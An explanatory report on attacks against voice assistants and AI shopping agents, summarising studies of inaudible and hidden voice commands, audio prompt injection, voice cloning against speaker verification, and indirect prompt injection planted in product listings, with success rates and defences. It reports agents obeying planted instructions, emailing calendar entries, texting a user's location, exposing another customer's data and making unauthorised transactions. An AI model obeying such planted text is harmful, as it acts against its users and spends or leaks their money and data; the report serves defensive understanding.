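| Light Commands | 17 speakers, phones and other devices | Up to 110 metres for some speakers, 5 to 20 metres for phones and tablets | Unlocking house doors and cars | Devices recognised the words of an order |
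| SurfingAttack | 17 phone models | Through the table under the phone | Reading private messages, making calls | None listed |
| NUIT | 17 phones, speakers and other devices | From a loudspeaker near the device | Playing music, controlling smart-home devices | None listed |

*Light Commands* tested four commands, including a purchase order and everyday requests such as asking the time. The researchers counted a command as successful if the device recognised every word three times in a row, so the order did not have to reach a checkout. In one range test, the device recognised the order in 90% of attempts at 20 metres and in none at 25 metres, where it still recognised the other three commands at least 80% of the time. The researchers also found that Google Home and Alexa speakers blocked purchases in voices they did not recognise but let the same voices unlock doors. At the security conference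 Black Hat, the team still listed unauthorised purchases among the possible consequences.

Sending a command by light requires a clear line of sight and careful aim. The most realistic trial took place at night, with the beam aimed from a tower 75 metres away, through closed double glazing, at a smart speaker by the window. A beam would not reach a speaker on the far side of Ruth's kitchen, out of view from outside. Anyone in the room might also notice the spot of light or hear the speaker respond when nobody had spoken to it.

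According to Dark Reading's *Hey, Siri*, NUIT also required the loudspeaker to be fairly loud and the commands to be very short, and it was unlikely to work on someone using earphones. An attacker had to imitate the owner's voice to command Siri, but the other assistants accepted any voice, including a robotic one.

More recent work has made these methods more reliable. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) again sent commands through a tabletop, but corrected for the way a solid surface smears sound. In tests on six phones, including an iPhone 13 and a Samsung Galaxy S24, the median success rate for waking the assistant was above 89.8%, compared with at most 74% for SurfingAttack. The median for getting the phone to carry out a command, such as turning on the camera or playing music, was above 82.8%. The commands described in the paper did not include purchases or payments.

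Every attempt worked at distances up to 55 centimetres, and the success rate fell to half between 1.1 and 1.6 metres, depending on the table's material. Loud background noise reduced success on the iPhone from 100% to 82%. The bigger obstacle is that an attacker would need to have hidden a device under the table beforehand and to have a recording of the owner's voice to imitate.

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sirens' Whisper*, used ordinary loudspeakers and much longer messages. Their main aim was jailbreaking, which means getting a language model to break its safety rules. When they targeted the commercial model Grok-4, 78% of the hidden prompts got an answer rather than a refusal at one metre, and 76% did at four metres. Recordings from an iPhone 14 Pro and a commercial microphone gave similar results, while those from a Redmi phone scored about ten points lower. A refusal counted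 as a failure even if the sound had arrived intact, so these figures don't show how often an ordinary request for coffee would get through. The researchers expect the method to carry other commands equally well, but their experiments concerned jailbreaks.

The researchers also tested whether people could hear the hidden signal. Thirty-two volunteers listened to two versions of a background recording, one with the signal and one without, and then tried to match a third sample to one of them. Depending on the background, they were right between 47.5% and 52.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. The youngest volunteer was 21, so the test didn't include children, who usually hear higher sounds than adults do. Ida might notice a signal that Ruth and Sam can't hear.

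### Sounds that people take for noise or music

Researchers have disguised commands as hiss or hidden them in songs for about a decade. Liu, Zhu and colleagues consider those early versions easy for users to notice and interrupt. Newer attacks are subtler and exploit the way people now ask AI systems to transcribe or summarize recordings.

In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens if an outsider alters a recording before the user passes it on. To a listener, the change sounds like the natural echo of a room. The outsider doesn't know what the user will ask, so the alteration has to work for any request.

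Across 13 models that process sound and text together, altered recordings caused six kinds of misbehaviour, with average success rates from 79% to 96%. Some of the misbehaviour was minor, such as refusing to do what the user asked. In the more serious tests, the recordings got models with tools to search the web, download files and email the user's calendar entries to somebody else. None of the tools could buy anything. Voxtral-Mini often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email, and the attack succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 83% and 95% for the other two models tested on that task.

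The team then tried the recordings on three commercial voice agents, two from Mistral AI and one on Microsoft's Azure service. Between 41% and 65% of the attempts to misuse tools succeeded. These rates somewhat overstate how effective the attack is, because the researchers used only recordings that had already worked on a model they ran themselves. They had also prepared the recordings with full knowledge of that model's inner workings.

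The researchers gave the recordings to the models directly as files, so the tests did not involve distance or room noise. That makes the method useless against a speaker that only listens to the kitchen, but Ruth's agent also reads her email, and a voice note can arrive as an attachment. It is less certain how noticeable the alteration would be. The researchers measured distortion against a version of the original that already had an echo, so the scores don't show whether Ruth would find the echo itself odd.

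### Speech hidden by other speech

Most earlier experiments assumed that nobody was talking when the hidden command arrived. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested commands that overlapped with the user's own request. They generated 2,160 audio samples by ten methods. Some were inaudible, some resembled noise, and others were clearly audible speech that a user might not follow, such as a foreign language or very fast talking.

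Eleven agents received these samples in a sandbox with simulated tools. The scenarios ranged from smart-home control to managing financial assets, which brings the study closer to payments than the others, but no money could move. Another language model, Qwen-Max, helped determine whether an agent had followed the hidden command. The table shows four of the agents and the average for all eleven.

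| Agent | Followed the hidden command | Did the user's task, no attack | Did the user's task, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.10% | 93.00% | 41.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.70% | 82.00% | 36.80% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 49.60% | 83.00% | 29.30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 26.95% | 42.00% | 10.10% |
| Average of all eleven | 49.37% | 75.95% | 25.22% |

Flash-Lite obeyed the hidden voice least often, probably in large part because of poor understanding, since it failed more than half of the users' ordinary requests even without an attack. Gemini 3 Pro completed the user's task more often than any other agent under attack, and came a close second to Qwen3-Omni-Flash (93.50%) without one, but it was also the most likely to obey the hidden voice. Better hearing therefore doesn't solve the problem, and may make it worse unless the agent also gets better at judging whose instructions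 to follow. The average rates of obeying the hidden voice also conceal wide variation by method, from 16% to 92% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Success rates were more uneven with real loudspeakers and microphones. At half a metre, the average fell from 69% when the sound came from straight ahead to 28% when it came from the side. At two to five metres, foreign-language speech worked in 10 of 12 combinations of distance and model, but 12 combinations are too few to give a dependable rate.

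The team also tested a commercial product, the Doubao AI Smartphone, whose assistant can operate other apps. Twenty volunteers from the researchers' laboratory asked it about the weather and a travel route while hidden commands played. About 60% of the inaudible commands succeeded, and few volunteers noticed them. Noise-like sounds attracted more attention. With foreign speech or dialect, people often noticed a voice but did not understand it. In a separate demonstration, the phone texted its user's live location to somebody else, but it did not make a payment.

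### What manufacturers have changed

Manufacturers have said little in public about changes to their microphones. When *Light Commands* appeared, Google and Amazon said they were reviewing the research and Apple declined to comment, according to Android Central's *Hackers can control your Google Home or Amazon Echo*. A year later the researchers were preparing to demonstrate the attack on a newer Echo but had not yet been able to test the fourth generation, according to IFSEC Global.

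In 2023 the US National Vulnerability Database, a public register of security flaws, added an entry (CVE-2023-33248) for two generations of Amazon's Echo Dot. According to the entry, the speakers acted on "a substantial fraction" of commands at pitches that adults often cannot hear and that authorised users essentially never use. Guenevere Chen, one of the NUIT researchers, told Dark Reading that the flaw was in the microphone's design and that manufacturers would need to address it. The later results on the Galaxy S24 and iPhone 14 Pro suggest that they had not fully done so when those phones came out.

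Progress has been slow for a practical reason. Shi, He and colleagues, who study laser attacks, point out that a firmware update often fixes a software flaw, but stopping an attack on the microphone itself may also require new hardware. A speaker that has been on Ruth's counter for five years may never get that hardware.

The researchers reported their findings from the 2026 studies of altered recordings and overlapping speech to companies, including Mistral and Microsoft in one case and the makers of Doubao and Qwen in the other. Liu, Li and colleagues say they do not claim that any company has confirmed or fixed the problem.

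### Better microphones

Light is the easiest signal to block. Sugawara and colleagues propose either a barrier inside the microphone that stops a straight beam but lets sound bend around it, or an opaque cover over the opening. Some manufacturers already coat the microphone's chip with dark resin. In the team's experiments, this coating removed only part of the effect, because light hitting the membrane still produced a signal. A cover only weakens the light, so a stronger beam could overcome it.

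On devices with several microphones, software could also reject a command that only one microphone picked up. A voice in the kitchen reaches all of them at similar strength, while a narrow beam of light reaches only one. This check would fail if the light covered the whole device.

The same principle works against ultrasound, which fades faster than audible sound as it travels. A defence called EarArray detects this by comparing the loudness at different microphones. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023), a survey, reports that EarArray recognised inaudible commands with 99.0% accuracy and found the attacker's direction with 97.89% accuracy. An accuracy figure combines missed attacks with refused genuine commands, so it doesn't show how many of Ruth's genuine orders the check would refuse. The SUAD researchers also object that such methods need dedicated hardware,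 which many phones lack.

Scientific American reports that a tablecloth or a soft foam phone case muffled attack signals sent through a table, but ordinary rubber cases did not.

### Looking for traces in the signal

An inaudible command can leave evidence in the recording, which may contain both the unwanted voice and some of the high-pitched sound that carried it. Software can check whether the two rise and fall together, which would not happen with ordinary speech.

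Ling and colleagues found that whether software can check for the high-pitched sound depends heavily on the device. The Redmi phone kept enough of the sound to make a check possible in principle. The iPhone and the commercial microphone filtered it out before any software could examine it. The filter did not stop the attack on those two devices, because the distortion had already created a voice in the normal range.

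SUAD garbles ultrasonic commands instead of detecting them. The phone plays a continuous inaudible signal that disrupts these commands but leaves normal speech intelligible. At a distance of half a metre, it blocked more than 98% of attempts by three methods, including DolphinAttack and SurfingAttack, and spoken requests still woke the assistant. Unlike detection, this defence doesn't require the phone to switch off its microphone or interrupt the user. But it works only against ultrasound, so it would not stop a foreign voice in the background or an altered voice note.

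Altered recordings have proved harder to catch. Chen and colleagues adapted several defences from text-based systems:

- Warning the model about planted instructions, with examples, reduced the attack's success by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour.
- Asking the model to check its own answer against the user's request caught 28% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless cases.
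- Hiding part of the audio and measuring how much the model's output changed did better, but even at its best setting it missed 21% of altered recordings and flagged 21% of harmless ones.

A more promising method examines attention, the weight a language model gives to different parts of its input. The altered recordings drew an unusual share of attention away from the user's words. A detector trained on this pattern caught 93% of the altered recordings, and 98% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers assumed an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to avoid it, the share caught fell to 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points. The company running the model would have to build the detector, because an app that only sends audio to a commercial service can't see the model's attention.

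### Separating overlapping voices

Liu, Li and colleagues built a defence for the case in which two voices arrive together. It splits the recording into a main voice and a fainter one, and ignores the second if it is very faint. Otherwise, it compares the two to judge whether they come from the same speaker. It also transcribes the fainter voice, so that laughter or a stray "hm" does not count as a command. The system blocks the request only if it finds a second speaker saying something meaningful. It doesn't need a stored sample of Ruth's voice, so it would work for guests too.

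The defence detected some types of attack with up to 96% accuracy. Averaged over the ten methods and eleven agents, it cut the success rate of hidden commands from about 49% to 14%. It beat two defences that relied on written instructions to the model. Because it examines the voice that ends up in the recording, it doesn't need the high-pitched traces that some phones remove. It still let through 34% of attacks using the DolphinAttack method and 29% of those in a foreign language. The researchers expect it to work less well against a recording or a good imitation of the user's own voice, since the two speakers would sound alike.

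The false rejections are a bigger worry for a family. The team mixed 200 harmless requests with background sound from each of six places. The defence wrongly blocked no more than 1.5% of them in a station, a street, a bus and a park, but it blocked 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting with several people talking.

Ruth's kitchen is quiet on some mornings, but on others there is about as much conversation as in the cafeteria. If she ordered coffee once a week in that noise, the defence would block about seven genuine orders a year, and there might well never be an attack for it to stop. But it might also catch an innocent mistake, such as the agent adding hot chocolate because Sam called across the room to Ida while Ruth was ordering. The researchers suggest asking the user for confirmation when the system is in doubt, and acknowledge that this is less convenient.

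### From the laboratory to a home or shop

The experiments show that the weakness is real, but their success rates don't measure the risk in a home, because the researchers chose the devices, placed the sound source and knew when the microphone was listening. In a home, an attacker using light would need a view of the speaker, and one sending a command through a table would first need to get underneath it. An attacker could reach tables and strangers' phones more easily in a shop or café, but people there move around, and the noise that hides a command from them can also stop the device from recognising it.

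When an agent can buy things, a hidden command has to get through more steps before any money moves. The command has to name a product the agent can find, and the order normally goes to the account holder's address, so an attacker who wanted the goods would still have to intercept the parcel. Paying through ChatGPT Wallet also involves a check of something like Ruth's face or fingerprint, which no sound can supply. None of the recent studies tested a hidden command against a complete checkout of this kind.

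There seems to be no confirmed case of a criminal using a hidden voice command to buy something or take money. Sugawara and colleagues write on their project page that they have seen no sign of malicious use of light. A January 2025 assessment of the Echo Dot flaw lists exploitation as "none", according to cvedb.faster.cz's *CVE-2023-33248* (2023), a copy of the official entry. Attacks could still have gone unnoticed. An unwanted purchase would leave a charge and an order confirmation, but the victim might well blame a false activation or a child.

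Ning Zhang, one of the SurfingAttack researchers, told Scientific American that planting devices under café tables takes far more work than sending a fraudulent email. He thought only someone determined to target a particular person would bother, which is a reason not to expect many cases.

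## Checking who is speaking

Ruth's smart speaker could refuse orders from Ida, a dinner guest or a television character if it could detect that the voice wasn't Ruth's or Sam's. Speaker verification software checks whether a voice belongs to a particular enrolled person. Voice assistants and telephone banks have used it for years, but software that imitates a particular person's voice has become cheap and convincing.

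### How a voice match works

A person first enrols by recording some speech. The software turns the recording into a voice profile, a list of numbers that describes how the voice sounds. The profile isn't itself a recording; the US investment firm Fidelity, for example, describes its version as an encrypted digital representation that works only with its own system.

When somebody speaks later, the software turns that speech into a second list of numbers and compares it with the first. A common method treats the two lists as arrows in a space with many dimensions and measures the angle between them. A smaller angle gives a higher score, and the software accepts the speaker if the score reaches a threshold.

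In this invented example, the threshold is 0.70 and Ruth usually scores about 0.85. With a heavy cold she scores 0.66, and the speaker refuses her. Her sister, who sounds a lot like her, scores 0.72 and gets through. A threshold of 0.75 would stop the sister, but Ruth would be refused more often. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US standards agency's rules for logging in, calls a false accept a "false match" and a false reject a "false non-match". Designers usually try hardest to avoid false matches, because a genuine user who is refused can try again or prove who she is in another way.

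Some systems ask for the same phrase every time. The Australian bank ANZ lets customers approve payments of more than $1,000 in its app by reading a fixed sentence aloud. This makes voices easier to compare because the words are always the same. A kitchen speaker that checks a whole order has to recognise Ruth from whatever she says.

### Playlists and purchases

Companies use voice profiles both to personalise a service and to protect it. If a smart speaker mistakes Sam for Ruth and plays the wrong music, Sam can ask again. The same mistake matters more when it lets Sam spend Ruth's money.

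Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?* mostly describes using voice recognition to personalise responses, such as by reading out the right person's calendar or skipping news they have already heard. According to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*, an account holder can also restrict orders to recognised voices and choose who may place them. The restriction doesn't cover Amazon Pay or digital purchases such as Kindle books and Prime videos, so Ruth would need another control to stop Ida from buying a film. Android Central's *How to prevent kids from making purchases on your Amazon Echo devices* describes an older option in which Alexa asked for a spoken code only if it didn't recognise the speaker.

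Google says its Voice Match feature can tell people apart, personalise answers and allow hands-free use. Google Assistant devices treat anyone whose voice they don't recognise as a guest and give guests no personal results. Google warns that someone who sounds like the user might still be able to see the user's calendar or send an email.

In 2020 Google tested Voice Match for approving purchases. TechSpot reported that Google limited the amount of each purchase and the number per day, and that it warned users that a similar voice or a recording might be able to approve a purchase. It is unclear whether Google accepts voice approval for purchases today.

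Apple's equivalent is Recognize My Voice. Schönherr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that such voice profiles were meant for convenience, not security, and did not affect whether a smart speaker activated. Apple's current position on using them for purchases is also unclear.

### How well software detects fake voices

A system that guards money has to reject imitations of the user's voice as well as other people's voices. The best public measurements come from ASVspoof, a series of contests in detecting fake speech. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 53 teams. The genuine speech came from almost 2,000 people reading English audiobooks on their own equipment. The fakes in the final test came from 16 methods that the teams hadn't seen in training. Seven of these methods were designed to fool the detector, the speaker verification software or both.

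One part of the contest tested whether detectors could tell real speech from fake, regardless of whose voice it was. The organisers later took four of the five best detectors from the category that allowed models trained on outside data and tested them on older collections too. Each test used 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake recordings. The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set so that it wrongly accepts fakes as often as it wrongly rejects genuine speech.

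| Test recordings | Best of the four detectors | Worst of the four |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% | 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% | 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, speaker verification | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| Celebrities and politicians, from social media and video sites | 6.9% | 14.7% |

The detectors did much worse on recordings from outside the contest they were built for, even though some of those fakes were a decade old. Wang and colleagues conclude that current detectors learn the quirks of particular collections of recordings. An error rate of 3% on a company's own test is therefore weak evidence of how well its detector would work in Ruth's kitchen.

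Another part of the contest tested whether systems could accept the right person while rejecting both other people and fakes. Among systems that used only the contest's permitted training data and reported separate scores for the voice match and the fake detection, the best had an error rate of 7.49%. This is the rate at which the system refuses the right person, accepts other people and accepts fakes when it is set so that all three rates are equal. If Ruth ordered coffee once a week, a system with that error rate would refuse her about four times a year.

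Systems that could use outside data did considerably better, but the contest ranked them by a combined cost instead of a plain error rate:

Cost = 1.58 × share of genuine users refused + 0.16 × share of other people accepted + 0.84 × share of fakes accepted

The winner scored 0.07, where lower is better. It must have refused fewer than 5% of genuine users and accepted fewer than 9% of fakes, because a higher rate of either error would have pushed its score above 0.07. The formula gives little weight to accepting other people, which is the error that matters most with a child in the house. A system could accept 40% of other people and still score below 0.07 if it made no other mistakes. The winner surely did much better than that, but readers can't confirm that from its score alone.

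All of these figures are based on the ideal threshold, chosen after seeing the answers, but a real product has to set its threshold beforehand. The detector that was best at separating real from fake speech would have accepted everything or rejected everything at many thresholds set in advance. Rescaling its scores fixed most of the problem, so this is easier to solve than poor detection, but a company has to notice it first.

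Some processing can also make genuine speech resemble a fake. Wang and colleagues found that detectors had particular trouble with speech compressed by a neural network, and they warn that software for cleaning up speech may leave similar traces. A smart speaker that removes kitchen noise before checking a voice might make that check harder.

### Recordings and live voices

A replayed recording is a different problem, because the voice in it really is the user's. Liveness detection tries to establish whether speech came from a person who is present or from a loudspeaker. In one test in *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), researchers recorded people speaking in a real room and played the recordings back in the same room through equipment of varying quality. ASVspoof 5 tested synthetic and converted voices, so its error rates don't show how well replays can be detected. *A survey of AI-generated voices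 and their detection* (2026) also associates replay mainly with earlier datasets.

Asking for a new phrase each time makes an old recording less useful. NIST similarly recommends that logins in general include something new, so that an old message no longer works. But a changing phrase helps much less against synthetic speech, which can contain any words.

### What voice cloning has changed

Cloning a voice now requires only a few seconds of speech and no special expertise, according to Wang and colleagues, and listeners can no longer tell the best clones from real speech. Most people have spoken for far longer than that in voicemail greetings, calls and videos.

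Tests on home assistants are older and gave mixed results. In *Hello, It's Me* (2021), Alexa accepted 62.2% of synthetic commands on average. At least two synthetic commands worked for each of the 14 participants, and the accepted commands included requests for financial transactions. In a few trials, another person using their real voice also got access to data that a voice profile was supposed to protect. In *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023), which used the voices of 10 volunteers, no clone made from a short sample woke Siri or Samsung's Bixby. Voice cloning and the assistants have both changed since then, so neither study gives a success rate for attacks on today's products.

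Most reports of fraud describe criminals deceiving people, which doesn't require getting past a voice check. The FBI warned in May 2025 about criminals who had used AI voice messages to impersonate senior US officials, as the Miami Herald reported. *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (McConvey, 2026) describes the theft of €95 million from the bank Fideuram through AI impersonation, but the theft isn't evidence that anyone defeated a voice login. If Ruth got a call from a convincing imitation of Sam, she could approve a payment herself, and her own voice would match.

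### What NIST and the banks say

The current edition of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which covers logins to government information systems, states that voice comparison "SHALL NOT be used". Amazon and private banks don't have to follow this rule. The rule appears alongside the requirements for detecting fake faces and fingerprints, which suggests that imitation was a main concern.

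NIST allows other biometrics only in combination with a physical item, such as a phone or security key. These systems must wrongly match no more than one impostor in 10,000 when tested with impostors who don't try to imitate the user. They should also refuse fewer than 5% of genuine attempts. The 7.49% in the ASVspoof contest is hundreds of times higher than the limit for false matches, though the two aren't directly comparable, because the contest figure includes fakes and a stricter threshold would accept fewer impostors.

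Many financial firms still trust voice to identify customers. Vanguard offers voice verification, and PLANADVISER reports that customers of the US retirement firm TIAA can use a voiceprint to identify themselves when they call to transfer money. Lloyds Bank tells customers that only they will be able to get into their accounts with their voice, and Fidelity says that a voiceprint cannot be duplicated. Fidelity may be right about the stored profile, but a fraudster who can imitate the customer's speech does not need to copy the profile.

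Banks have some evidence that voice checks help prevent fraud. HSBC UK (2021) said that its voice check, used by about 2.8 million active customers, had stopped almost £249 million of attempted telephone fraud in a year, and that the rate of attempts had fallen by half. These are the bank's own figures from before the latest cloning software, and they don't include how much fraud got past the check.

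In early 2026 an ombudsman at the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, also found a bank's use of a voice check reasonable. In *DRN-5929733*, a customer of the bank first direct couldn't pass the check and blamed the way it handled regional accents. The ombudsman found no evidence of that and thought a poor phone connection might have been responsible. She accepted the check partly because a voice "cannot be guessed or imitated like a password or PIN". That is hard to reconcile with the cloning research, though she was judging whether the bank had treated one customer fairly and had not tested the technology.

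In 2024 OpenAI urged businesses to phase out voice-based authentication, and its chief executive has said that AI has "defeated" this method, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI Has ‘Defeated’ Bank Voice ID Protections*.

Some suppliers have also pulled out of voice biometrics. *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that Amazon's cloud business announced in May 2025 that it would end its call-centre product, and that Google removed its own from its website two months later. The consultant Matt Smallman told Mitchell that synthetic speech had increased the risk to the companies' reputations, and that their products also lacked features that top banks needed. Biometric Update reported that call centres could move their customers' voice data from Amazon to Pindrop, a specialist firm, so Amazon's decision wasn't a rejection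 of voice in general. It also didn't affect Alexa.

Smallman also expected Microsoft's older product to fade away. But in August 2026 the company announced a new one, which can verify callers who reach a business's AI agent (Microsoft, *Use voice biometrics to authenticate for increased security*, 2026).

Clear public examples of banks dropping voice login are harder to find than examples of suppliers leaving the market. The more visible change is that banks are adding other checks. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* describes banks combining voice with a PIN or security question. Charles Schwab's *Schwab voice ID Service* (2014) already said that riskier transactions might still need a PIN. ANZ customers must log in to the app before the voice check, so a cloned voice alone wouldn't be enough.

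### What a match is worth in Ruth's kitchen

The best argument for keeping voice matching at home is that most unauthorised speakers there aren't trying to fool it. Ruth's daughter Ida might ask for hot chocolate, or an actor on television might say something that sounds like an order, but neither would be imitating Ruth's voice. The check can stop many such orders without any effort from Ruth, and if it fails, the likely result is an unwanted parcel at her door.

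The voice check is much weaker against a deliberate fraudster. Ruth's voice isn't secret, and she can't change it after someone copies it, as she could change a password. The agent therefore has good reason to stop and ask for other proof if the voice doesn't match, but a match is still a poor reason to send $5,000 to a stranger.

Even a perfect voice check would establish only who spoke, not what they intended. It would correctly recognise Ruth when she told Sam to "get two" at the shop, although she wasn't ordering anything from the agent. It would also do nothing about the twelve bags. Amazon's setting lets Ruth choose who can order, but it doesn't limit Sam to the usual order.

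NIST similarly distinguishes recognising someone from establishing that they meant to log in. A phone's front camera may capture its owner's face while she is doing something else, so NIST requires a deliberate act as well, such as pressing a button. An always-on microphone in a family kitchen has the same problem, since it hears Ruth all day and she is usually talking to somebody else.

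## Instructions hidden in pages and messages that an agent reads

A voice check covers only what reaches the microphone. After Ruth asks for coffee, her agent also reads search results, product descriptions, reviews and sometimes email, mostly written by strangers. Any of that text could contain an instruction planted for the agent. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the instruction comes from material the agent fetched rather than from its user.

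### Why a model can treat information as an order

An ordinary shopping program keeps a seller's description in a field reserved for text. It displays the description but never acts on it, whatever the seller wrote.

An agent built on a language model has no such field. Before each step, its software combines the developer's rules, Ruth's request, a record of the steps so far and the contents of the latest page into one stream of text. The model reads all of it and produces the next action. Labels mark which parts came from the user and which from a web page, and developers train models to give the user's part more authority. But training only makes a model likely to follow the labels, whereas the shopping program can't run a description as an instruction.

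The model can't ignore every instruction on a page either. A coffee roaster's site may include an instruction to choose a grind before adding beans to the basket, and an agent that ignored it couldn't finish the order. So the model has to judge which instructions belong to the task, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

### Where outside text enters a coffee order

Suppose the usual is out of stock, and Ruth asks the agent to find another one-kilogram bag for less than $30.

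| Step | What the agent reads | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Ruth's sentence | Ruth |
| Working out what "the usual" is | Past orders and email | Shops, and anybody who can email Ruth |
| Search | Titles, short descriptions, advertisements | Sellers and advertisers |
| Comparison | Product pages and reviews | Sellers, customers, and people posing as customers |
| Basket | Price, delivery charge, suggested extras | The shop |

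The agent reads outside text at every step after the first. That text tends to stay in its context, so a review that the agent read while comparing beans can still affect what it does when it reaches the basket.

Planted text can cause two kinds of unwanted purchase. The agent might buy something Ruth never asked for, such as a grinder. Software can catch this by comparing the basket with her request. The agent might also buy the one-kilogram bag she asked for, at $27, but choose the seller because of text that seller planted. That purchase would pass both the comparison and a $30 spending limit.

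### An experiment with basketball shoes

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested whether a dishonest merchant could steer a shopping agent. They built the agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and used Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which records the buyer's approvals in signed mandates. Four programs running the same model acted as the shopping assistant, the merchant, the payment processor and the keeper of the user's payment details. Every run used invented data and the same request for a new pair of outdoor basketball shoes.

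The researchers ran each condition ten times. The planted product never came first in the normal runs, but it came first in all ten runs where its description contained hidden instructions. In six of those ten, the ranking clearly contradicted something the user wanted, such as a particular brand. In the other four, the product partly fitted the request, so the cause was less obvious. The mandates remained valid throughout because the manipulation happened before there was anything to sign.

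Another ten runs involved no seller's text and tested whether a malicious user could get another customer's data by typing misleading requests. The agent exposed another user's data in two runs and partly attempted to in three more. In one failure, it accepted the user's claim to be somebody else and fetched the data without checking again. Ordinary code that releases only the logged-in customer's records should prevent this even if the model accepts the false claim. Debi and colleagues recommend that kind of check outside the model.

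Ten runs give only rough estimates. At 95% confidence, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%, and two out of ten with a rate from about 3% to 56%. The study also used only one shopping task and a 2025 model that Google has since replaced several times. It measured which product came first, not which one the user paid for, and the user still had to approve the basket.

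A planted listing must also appear in the search results before it can influence the agent. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) points out that widely used tests of product ranking skip this step by giving the model every candidate at once, so they can't show how often an attack would get through a real shop's search engine.

### How often newer agents obey planted text

The best recent models do far better. The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to plant instructions that AI agents will follow, and turns the most successful attacks into a benchmark. The attackers' goals include stealing data and triggering unintended payments. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded at least once in 15 attempts. The figures come from the September 2026 system cards (safety reports published with a model) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI.

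| Model | Attacker succeeded within 15 attempts | Defences during the test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | General blocking filters, none specific to prompt injection | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | The same | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI's safeguards switched on | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Whatever Google applies to its public service | Anthropic |

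Anthropic's report used 1,804 attacks and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used 1,810, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable. Most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison had rates between 24% and 53%.

Fable 5.1 did worst when it operated a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, as an agent may do on an ordinary shop's website. In those scenarios, the attacker succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.0% when the agent used software tools directly.

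Overall, single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time. That is a low risk for one household, but a planted listing can reach many households. Most dishonest sellers would probably succeed less often, because Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models.

These scores also depend on how new the attacks are. In July 2026, The Decoder reported a Gray Swan rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. By September, the rate for the same model was 4.8%, but the test in Anthropic's report had 670 more attacks and nine more scenarios, and the testing conditions had changed somewhat.

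*BrowseSafe++* (2026) shows how much a fixed set of attacks can miss. It tested seven models as browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, first with the original planted text and then with up to 64 attempts per task. In those attempts, the attacker could revise the text in response to what the agent did. Some attacks aimed only to change the agent's answer, and others to change something in an application. The table shows five of the models.

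| Model | Original attack | Revised attack, all goals | Revised: change the answer | Revised: change something in an application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 79% | 86% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 93% | 97% | 84% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95% | 97% | 91% |

The last two columns roughly correspond to the two kinds of unwanted purchase. Adding a grinder to the basket changes something in an application, while recommending the wrong beans changes only an answer, which Ruth may then approve. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded about five times as often when they aimed only to change its answer.

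None of these five models was among the newest by the end of 2026, and allowing 64 attempts with feedback favors the attacker. Anthropic says of its own adaptive tests that real attackers usually don't know the exact system they face and are easier to detect when they try repeatedly.

### Tests on agents that people use

OpenAI tested its Dots with malicious emails, including some meant to divert payments. In each of 100 runs, a Dot received 334 harmless emails and 166 attacks. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. In a separate test, attacking software revised one email at a time in response to the Dot's behaviour, and all 2,638 attempts failed.

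This is the strongest published result for an agent that can shop, though it has two weaknesses. First, the 166 attacks in a run all went to the same Dot, so they weren't independent trials. Zero successes in 100 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3% of runs. Second, the attacks came from a version of GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI uses to train its models to resist prompt injection, so a Dot may resist these emails better than emails from other attackers.

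People who tested the Dots by hand, including on shopping tasks, found some weaknesses. OpenAI tightened the rules on when a Dot must ask the user for approval. It says the remaining attacks typically need a lot of preparation and are often hard to reproduce.

An agent can also spend money wrongly when nobody is attacking it. In another set of OpenAI's tests, which used ambiguous instructions and easily confused items, GPT-6 Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions was 4.3% even with the approval rules in place. OpenAI designed those tasks to be difficult, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower.

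The Decoder reported that no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. Such results depend heavily on the test conditions. In September, Anthropic explained that it had developed its browser attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and reused them on newer models, where they still succeed if additional safeguards are off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes.

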